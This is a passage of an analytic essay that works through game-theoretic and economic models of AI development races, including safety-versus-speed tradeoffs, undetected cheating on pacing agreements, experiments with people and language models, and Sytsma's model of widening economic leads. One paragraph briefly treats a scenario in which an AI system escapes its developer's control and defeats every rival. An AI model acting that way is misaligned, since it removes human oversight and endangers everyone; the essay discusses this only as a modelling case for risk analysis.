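*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to states. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises without punishment, so its rivals may have good reason to go to war before it gains that advantage. The essay suggests that better lie detection could make promises more credible, as could AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) casts more doubt on whether such a war would happen, because superintelligence is still theoretical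 and destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. But it accepts that states might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very rapidly (an "intelligence explosion").

The LAD model does not include a strike of this kind, since nobody attacks before the leader finishes takeoff. If governments could attack during takeoff, takeoff time would no longer cancel out, because a longer takeoff would give them more time to act.

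### One round, with hidden choices

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein justify assuming a single round by arguing that the first clash between two AGIs will probably settle the outcome. This is reasonable if a completed defence always holds, since a leader that fails once would fail again. If defences are imperfect, a leader with a 20 per cent chance of success in each attack has a 67 per cent chance of winning at least once in five independent attempts. But its rival could retaliate between attempts, which makes a failed attack more dangerous for the leader. Repeated rounds wouldn't necessarily make the systems cooperate because, as Fearon points out, the threat of future punishment doesn't deter an opponent that can eliminate you in the first round.

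The model also assumes that neither system sees what the other has chosen. Suppose a leader will attack only if its chance of victory is at least 60 per cent. It would certainly beat an undefended laggard, has a 40 per cent chance against a defended one, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Its overall chance is 70 per cent, so it attacks. If the laggard could see the leader preparing to attack and always defended in response, the leader's chance would fall to 40 per cent and it would hold back. If instead the leader could see whether the laggard was preparing a defence, it would attack only when it saw none, and the probability of a unipolar outcome would be 50 per cent.

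## Adding the developers' choice of speed

Developers can change the length of the lag by cutting corners on safety or by breaking an agreement to slow down, but the model so far does not include these choices.

Several game-theoretic models use developers' choice of speed to calculate both the chance of finishing first and the chance of disaster, which usually means losing control of the winner's system. A modeller should keep these probabilities separate, because a choice that makes disaster more likely may have any effect, or none, on who wins.

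### Buying speed with safety

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model that much of the later work builds on. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes its rules. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

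How much risk teams will take depends on the enmity between them, e. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. It therefore doesn't mind who wins safely when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s₁, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s₁ − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s₁ − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s₁(1 − e). The laggard therefore prefers to win if

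s₁ − Δ > s₁(1 − e),

which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e. The leader can prevent this by setting its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is at least e. Going any lower would only make its own victory riskier.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. It is certain to finish first, but there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it could be perfectly safe and still finish first. The leader takes risks only because the laggard might cut corners, even though the laggard never wins in either case.

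The most capable team always wins, however many there are, but extra teams make disaster more likely because they tend to narrow the gap in capability between the best two. If e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of disaster is then n/(n + 1), which is 67 per cent with two teams, 83 per cent with five and 91 per cent with ten.

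Emery and colleagues object that the smallest advantage in performance decides this race, whereas real technology races also depend on luck. They replace the rule with the difference version of the contest success function, a logistic formula, and call its parameter, m, the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose two teams are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 52 per cent if m is 1, to 73 per cent if m is 10, and to almost 100 per cent if m is 100. They find that, under most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by more.

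Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar formula for two states that are trying to build superintelligence. If both make the same choice, the leader finishes first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability, σ is "technological uncertainty" and e is here the usual mathematical constant. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a speed boost of (1 − s)/σ, which has the same effect on the odds as an extra 0.15 of capability.

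The table shows what this means for a leader that is 0.2 ahead when σ is 0.1.

| Choices | Leader wins safely | Laggard wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Only the laggard races | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Both race | 75% | 10% | 15% |

If both developers race, their speed boosts cancel out. The leader still has an 88 per cent chance of finishing first, and the only change is that whoever finishes first now has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If only the laggard races, its chance of finishing first rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

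Two of the model's terms are misleading. A "pause" doesn't stop the race, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, but more slowly and without risk. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always builds it. In practice σ measures luck, and raising it has the same effect as making the race less decisive.

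### Knowing where the rival stands

The 2016 model's most surprising result is that, if the teams are hostile enough, disaster becomes more likely as they learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Emery and colleagues show that this depends on the race being highly decisive.

In the model, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Competitors that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. Competitors that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race. In a less decisive race, public knowledge of everyone's capability is often safer than each competitor knowing only its own, because competitors that are unsure of their position keep taking risks.

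This makes it hard to say whether publishing test results makes an AI race safer. The leading developers are only a few months apart on public tests, so they may well be in the close group. But nobody has measured how decisive the race is.

Emery and colleagues also model harm from the losers' systems. The more the overall risk depends on the losers' safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, which cut more corners, and every competitor has a reason to rely on the others' safety work instead of doing its own. This is especially concerning in a multipolar outcome, because the losers' systems will still be running.

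### When the laggard can catch up

The models above fix each competitor's capability at the start. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), knowledge grows by chance, so a laggard may catch up with or overtake the leader. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period.

In every period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes a weaker version it understands better. Using the more powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

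If the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and each has a 25 per cent chance of advancing per period, the laggard has a 43 per cent chance of catching up before the leader reaches level 3, as long as both wait. Whether the leader waits depends on how dangerous the technology is.

The next table applies the model's rules to one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, in which enmity is fairly low. The columns differ only in the risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. Where several equilibria exist, the table uses the safest.

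| Eventual outcome | 15% risk per deployment | 21% risk per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wins | 82% | 77% |
| Laggard wins | 2% | 20% |
| Disaster | 16% | 4% |

When the technology's risk is 21 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard draws level they use the weaker version. Lowering the risk to 15 per cent quadruples the chance of disaster, because both states then deploy their most powerful version immediately. It also removes nearly all of the laggard's chance of winning. Lowering the risk below 15 per cent does make the race safer, since neither state can become any more reckless.

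In this model, a close race can be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, because the laggard gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it is level. Stafford and colleagues compare a laggard in this position to a runner who can win only by taking a short cut. With moderate enmity, or a laggard too weak to have much chance, the risk is higher once the laggard has caught up.

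### When self-interest favours holding back

Competitors might also choose to go slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when two countries would do so. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The country that builds it receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

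When both choose the baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Accelerating alone therefore benefits a country if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If its rival is already accelerating, the country loses c whatever it does, so it always does better by accelerating too.

Suppose x is 0.3, A is 10 and B is 2. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, before subtracting c.

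| Choices | Country's chance of being first | Its payoff if c = 1 | Its payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| It alone accelerates | 70% | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 50% | 5 | 4 |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries accelerate and each gets 5, instead of the 6 each would get if both held back. When c is 2, it becomes a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable if each country trusts the other, because neither wants to accelerate first. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get 2.4 instead of 4.

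In the RAND game, a country never gains by holding back alone, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues it sometimes does. Their model makes the risk depend on the winner's safety, so a careful state that wins prevents the disaster. In the RAND game, both countries incur c even if the careful one wins. The right assumption depends on the danger. A careful winner might prevent a rival from ever completing an unsafe AGI, but it could do nothing about a crisis that the rival's haste had already caused.

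Roussel and colleagues use C for the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Suppose two states are level, σ is 0.1 and losing the race safely is worth 0. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of finishing first, so it can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is therefore better against a rival that pauses if C is more than about 1.6, and against a rival that races if C is more than about 9. Between these values the states again face a coordination game.

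Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In an unequal race, only one side may hold back. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing unless C is above about 3.6. When C is 2, the leader therefore pauses while the laggard races, which gives the laggard a 38 per cent chance of finishing first.

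Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards these thresholds. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern but don't give a value for C, and a government can sign a declaration without giving up a lead. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

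### Agreements and undetected cheating

Countries and companies can also change course during a race. In a repeated version of the RAND game, each round has a probability p that nobody builds AGI. If nobody does, both countries earn an interim return and choose again. If they fix their strategies at the start and earn the same interim returns whatever they do, repeating the game changes nothing.

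Repetition helps if they can react. Suppose both agree to choose the baseline and to accelerate for ever once either breaks the agreement. A country that cheats has better odds only if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected gain is 1 − p times what it was before. But it also guarantees that AGI will arrive during a race. With equal interim returns, the agreement holds if

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

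If p is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.16, so a cost of 1 is easily enough to sustain restraint. The same cost produced a prisoner's dilemma, though, when the countries chose only once.

However, this result is fragile. If an accelerating country earns just 0.1 more than a careful one in each round without AGI, it earns 0.9 more over the nine such rounds expected before AGI arrives. The agreement then fails, because it needs a cost of at least 1.06. AI companies that earn money from every new model are probably in this position.

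Punishment also depends on noticing that someone has cheated. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a slower rate, g. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace" the frontier, which in the model means advancing at speed g.

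Suppose a month of work at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 2 per cent and lowers its rival's by 1 per cent, and safety research advances at half speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow by an extra 0.5 per cent a month. If the risk of disaster while ahead of safety research is constant, pacing can last only if that risk is at least 0.5 per cent a month. Above 1 per cent a month, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable. Between 0.5 and 1 per cent a month, the firms might race or pace.

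These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. If a new model becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, after a delay L, a cheating firm can work at full speed for a time L before its rival responds. Two firms that started level will then be L(1 − g) apart. If g is one half, six months of undetected cheating produces a lead equal to three months' work at full speed.

That lead can be used directly as the lag in the LAD model. Once the rival is also working at full speed, it needs three months to get to where the cheat was when it was caught. If the required head start is ten days, 20 days of undetected cheating would be enough.

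Pacing can survive some delay. In the example, if the firms also discount future profits by 1.5 per cent a month, it survives a delay of up to about ten months when the risk is 0.55 per cent a month, and up to about 21 months when the risk is 0.6 per cent. When the risk is above 1 per cent, it survives any delay. These figures are probably too optimistic for a race towards dominance, because profits in the model change smoothly with the size of the lead. In the LAD model, a few extra days could decide the outcome, which makes cheating far more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside the companies, which would shorten the delay.

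### How people and language models race

All of these models assume that competitors work out their best choice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models behave in a simple race between two companies. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han with 341 participants.

In each round, a player chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1.0, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and also earns more points. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or 50 after a tie. The winner then risks losing everything it has earned. The chance of this loss is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

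Even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, as in the 2016 model. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win and carries a 10 per cent risk, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe and 12 for always choosing Unsafe.

Pham and colleagues compared 340 complete human records with 420 from seven language models, 60 per model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People also differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did.

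People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. The size of the risk seemed to matter less than theory predicts. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in choices between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, whereas a model based on evolutionary game theory predicts that Unsafe choices fall from 98 to 2 per cent over that range. If developers behave in the same way, those who fall behind will take more risks to catch up, so lags will be shorter than a model with fixed speeds implies.

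That condition is doubtful. Participants were playing for points, and the setback hurt only the winner, so the game can't show whether people would endanger everyone to win. The language models' choices are even harder to interpret. Telling a model to play a risk-seeking character instead of a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

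They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. These results don't support the prediction that more competitors mean more risk, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

### From finishing first to dominance

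None of these models can give the probability of a multipolar outcome without additions. In the RAND game, exactly one country builds AGI. Roussel and colleagues end the race at the first superintelligence, although they accept that a loser might continue and build its own. Stafford and colleagues end the game when one state gains a decisive strategic advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm can defeat the other, and both survive unless there is a disaster.

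A modeller can include the developers' choice of speed by using it to adjust the lag and then applying the LAD condition. In the exponential race described earlier, with ten developers, an average development time of 48 months and a required head start of six months, the first developer has a sufficient lead 32 per cent of the time. Suppose that racing cuts the average to 36 months and gives the winner's system a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of a sufficient lead falls to 22 per cent because the gaps between developers shrink. If disasters are equally likely whatever the lead, the chances are 19 per cent for a unipolar outcome without a disaster, 66 per cent for a multipolar outcome without a disaster and 15 per cent for a disaster.

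The disasters may belong in one of the other categories. If "disaster" means that an AI system escapes its developer's control and defeats every rival, the outcome is unipolar, with the system as the winner. Adding the disasters to the 19 per cent then gives 34 per cent, slightly more than without the race. If "disaster" means a war or an engineered pandemic that leaves nobody in charge, the outcome is neither unipolar nor multipolar.

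The chance of dominance also affects how fast developers choose to go. If the winner's advantage of 8 in the RAND example came only with dominance, and being first led to dominance half the time, the expected advantage would be 4 and the gain from racing would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. With c at 1, that would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A modeller who wants a consistent answer therefore has to guess the chance of dominance, work out how fast developers would go, recalculate the lag and the chance of dominance, and repeat until that chance stops changing.

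## Letting the lead grow or shrink over time

Developers can change a lead by speeding up or slowing down, but it can also change while everyone's effort stays the same. Rivals may copy the leader and catch up, or the leader may use its better technology to improve faster. Earlier technologies mostly spread, so many economists expect early leads in AI to fade. Others think one power could end up far ahead of the rest even if capabilities improve gradually.

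### The dispute about copying

Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. With that speed-up, the equivalent lead is between four months and three years. He thought an AI project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would go on at roughly today's pace while invention sped up. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built a bomb four years after the United States did. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

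He later withdrew a central part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 10 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The project is then a year ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the project needs 100 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. If it has only 20, twice as many as before, its lead shrinks to about ten weeks.

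A project that makes all its own discoveries avoids this problem. But if a project gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does. Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of four months to three years would be enough, but he is much less sure that anyone could keep one in a race where progress is widely shared.

Tom Davidson makes a different argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Once AI can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, so the larger of two isolated economies would grow faster. His example uses the formula

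Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If one country starts twice as large as another and grows at 3 per cent a year, the smaller one starts at 1.5 per cent. The larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 20 years, 11 times after 30 and about 100 times after 33. Measured in time, the smaller country is 33 years behind throughout.

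Davidson then considers how trade and copying would affect this result. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters, so a country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the rest if the rest traded with one another. It would need more than half. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

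He finds copying a much stronger objection. AI does mental work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials. Most of these are outside the leading country, so competing AI companies would have good reason to sell their services abroad, and many of the new machines would be built there. He tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

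Kokotajlo challenged this in an online discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that people who take apart a foreign product to copy it work at human speed, so if the leader is improving 100 times faster than normal, the copy will be obsolete before it is finished. Davidson replied that superhuman AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Kokotajlo had been imagining a follower without such AI, while Davidson had been imagining one with a slightly worse system or paid access to the leader's.

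Davidson accepted that a follower six months behind might copy too slowly. He guessed that the leader's advantage could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected the follower to get almost equally good AI once software progress slowed, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come. The remaining disagreement was whether the leader could acquire more than half of the world's useful machines and factories before then.

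### Three gaps and three equations

Sytsma cites both Davidson and Kokotajlo's original essay in the report that introduces the decisive economic advantage (DEA) model. The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc:

- The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's technology is.
- The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more its economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more capacity it has to run AI systems.

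Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close the others. In a post about the report, Sytsma cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose efficiency gains helped close a gap in capability but not in deployment or infrastructure. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the contest between the United States and China as an "AI diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI.

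All the gaps are differences in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change at these rates per year:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + λhΔh + μΔy

(Here λ and ρ have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas.)

The first term in each equation is the leader's temporary head start, which lasts a set number of months and then fades. Each λ measures how the size of a gap affects its growth. A negative value means the gap tends to close, as it would if the follower copied the leader. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in about five years. A positive λx means better technology helps the leader improve its technology, so a wider gap grows faster.

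The other terms link the gaps to one another. Running AI systems widely produces experience and data that improve the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the shortage limits deployment (τ), and the technology improves only through the systems it can run. A higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

The last equation uses the income gap, Δy. If capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, Δy = Δx + Δz. If capital adjusts slowly, the income gap starts at 70 per cent of that sum and rises to the full amount as the leader builds up its capital. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in both cases.

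### When the lead feeds itself

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start has faded, and both λx and λz are negative. Each gap would then close if the other were zero. The technology gap widens only if learning from deployment outweighs copying:

βΔz > |λx|Δx.

The deployment gap widens only if the pull of better technology outweighs the spread of AI use to the follower:

ρΔx > |λz|Δz.

Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling the gaps shows when both can widen together:

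βρ > λxλz.

Sytsma calls this loop a "development flywheel". It can make a lead grow forever, even if rivals copy the technology, as long as the two blocs don't start exactly level.

Self-improving technology is the other way the lead can widen. If λx is positive and λz is negative, their product is negative, so βρ always exceeds it and the lead always widens. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion, although the definition includes a λx of 0.01, which is far milder than the name suggests.

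Scarce hardware breaks the direct loop between technology and deployment, because the leader can use more AI only by building more hardware. With fast capital, and λx and λh + μ both negative, the lead then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The loop now runs from income to hardware, from hardware to learning, and back to income. It is usually weaker because μ is much smaller than ρ in most of Sytsma's runs. But a bottleneck can still protect the leader if higher income lets the leader build hardware faster than the follower. Slow capital delays the effect on income without changing either inequality, although it adds conditions for stability when hardware is scarce.

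### Testing the published scenarios

Sytsma illustrates the model with four named scenarios, which readers can check by hand using the two inequalities. In the flywheel scenario, β and ρ are both 0.9, each λ is −0.2 and μ is 0.1. With plentiful hardware, the lead widens because βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is only 0.04. With scarce hardware, the lead still widens because 0.09 is greater than −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02.

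The "stable gap" scenario sets β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4, μ to 0.05 and each λ to −0.15. With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow without limit, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is greater than −0.15 × −0.15 = 0.0225. Scarce hardware prevents this, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015.

| Scenario | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
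|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | The lead shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | The lead shrinks if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | The lead widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | The lead widens |

According to the equations, the flywheel's gaps would eventually double about once a year if hardware were plentiful. The gaps are measured in logarithms, so one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one, and the next makes it sixteenfold. But the leader's use of AI soon outgrows its hardware, and each doubling then takes about four and a half years. In the intelligence explosion scenario, where λx is only 0.1, a doubling takes almost five years, so the gaps grow no faster than in the flywheel scenario.

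Even the stable gap slowly shrinks. Once hardware is scarce, it halves about every 32 years, so it looks stable in a 20-year simulation. A follower in this scenario would eventually catch up, though perhaps too late to matter.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run drew its uncertain parameters independently, with every value in a range equally likely.

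| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Loss of value of past research at the lower end, estimates of AI-driven software progress at the upper |
| λz, effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
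| μ, effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Investment of 0.3 to 10 per cent of national output |
| β and ρ, links between technology and deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| φ, ξ and ψ, the leader's initial advantages | 0 to 1 a year | Chosen to include extreme cases |

Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap to mark extreme leads. With that gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would invest ten times the follower's entire output every year.

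| Head start | Capital | Lead eventually closes | Lead widens but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
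| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common, because the lead has less far to grow to reach the hundredfold mark. It hardly changes how often the lead closes, because the inequalities don't contain the head start.

The head start alone can cover much of that distance. The initial advantages average 0.5 a year, so with fast capital, a typical six-month head start makes the leader's income about 65 per cent higher before any feedback or catching up. A typical 24-month head start makes it more than seven times higher, and the most extreme one about 55 times. The 24-month results therefore partly show what happens after one bloc has already pulled far ahead.

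Technology fed on itself (λx was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold mark, or 96 per cent. The loop through hardware accounted for 80 more, and the flywheel with plentiful hardware for only two, mainly because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware limit. A positive λx does not show that self-improvement was the main reason a run reached the mark. Runs with a positive λx took ten years on average to get there, and the others tended to take longer.

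### Intervening early or late

Sytsma then tested two policies a follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, strengthens the hardware bottleneck, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the leader's foreign markets, mainly by reducing ρ.

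The next table gives the share of hundredfold leads that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy and strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

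The flywheel scenario shows why denial works better against the slower routes. Under the medium version with scarce hardware, βμ falls from 0.09 to 0.058, while λx(λh + μ) rises from 0.02 to 0.034. The lead still widens, but it takes more than 12 years to double instead of four and a half. Containment does much less because neither ρ nor λz affects whether the lead widens when hardware is scarce.

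The poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend on how Sytsma defined the policies. Lowering λx by 0.04 makes it negative only if it started below 0.04, which is true of 8 per cent of the positive values in the range. The strong version lowers it by 0.06, which is enough for 12 per cent of them. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research would do better in the model. The simulations can't show whether any real policy could have such an effect.

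Denial works better against self-reinforcing technology if it starts before the income gap reaches five to one. Strong denial then prevents up to about a quarter of the hundredfold leads, compared with 11.5 per cent when it starts at the fivefold mark. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. This conclusion is less convincing for the other causes, where strong denial works about equally well from any of the earlier starting points, and is three times as successful as weak denial at the fivefold mark. The percentages for self-reinforcing technology also come from only about 80 runs.

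### What the share of runs means

About half of the runs reach a hundredfold gap, but this is largely because of the range for λx. The range is −0.30 to 0.50, so 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5 per cent of the draws assume that a lead in technology reinforces itself. All of those draws diverge when hardware is plentiful.

Most of the other draws would diverge too. With β and ρ each drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that their product is greater than a number c is

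1 − c + c × ln(c).

Here c is λxλz, which averages only 0.034 when λx is negative. Averaging the formula over the two ranges gives 86 per cent. With plentiful hardware, the total share of draws that meet an instability condition is therefore 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.86, or about 95 per cent.

With scarce hardware and fast capital, the same kind of calculation gives about 80 per cent. The published share of runs in which the lead widens is between 76 and 80 per cent, much closer to this figure than to the earlier one, which suggests that hardware limits deployment in most runs. In either case, the ranges alone make a widening lead the usual result.

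A modeller who disagrees with the range for λx can roughly correct the headline figure. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or 78 per cent, reached the hundredfold mark. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 did, or 5.5 per cent. If q is the modeller's own probability that the technology gap feeds itself, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about

0.78q + 0.055(1 − q).

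This gives 20 per cent when q is 0.2, the average published share of 51 per cent when q is 0.625, and about 71 per cent when q is 0.9. The correction changes only how likely λx is to be positive and keeps Sytsma's spread of values on each side of zero.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, as Sytsma uses them. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automating AI research might make it three to six times faster. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up, so the extra progress is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. He assumes that half of it affects the quality of the technology and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying:

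0.25 × 0.5 × 4.2 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.5. A threefold speed-up would give 0.35 and a sixfold one 0.88, before any change to the two assumed fractions.

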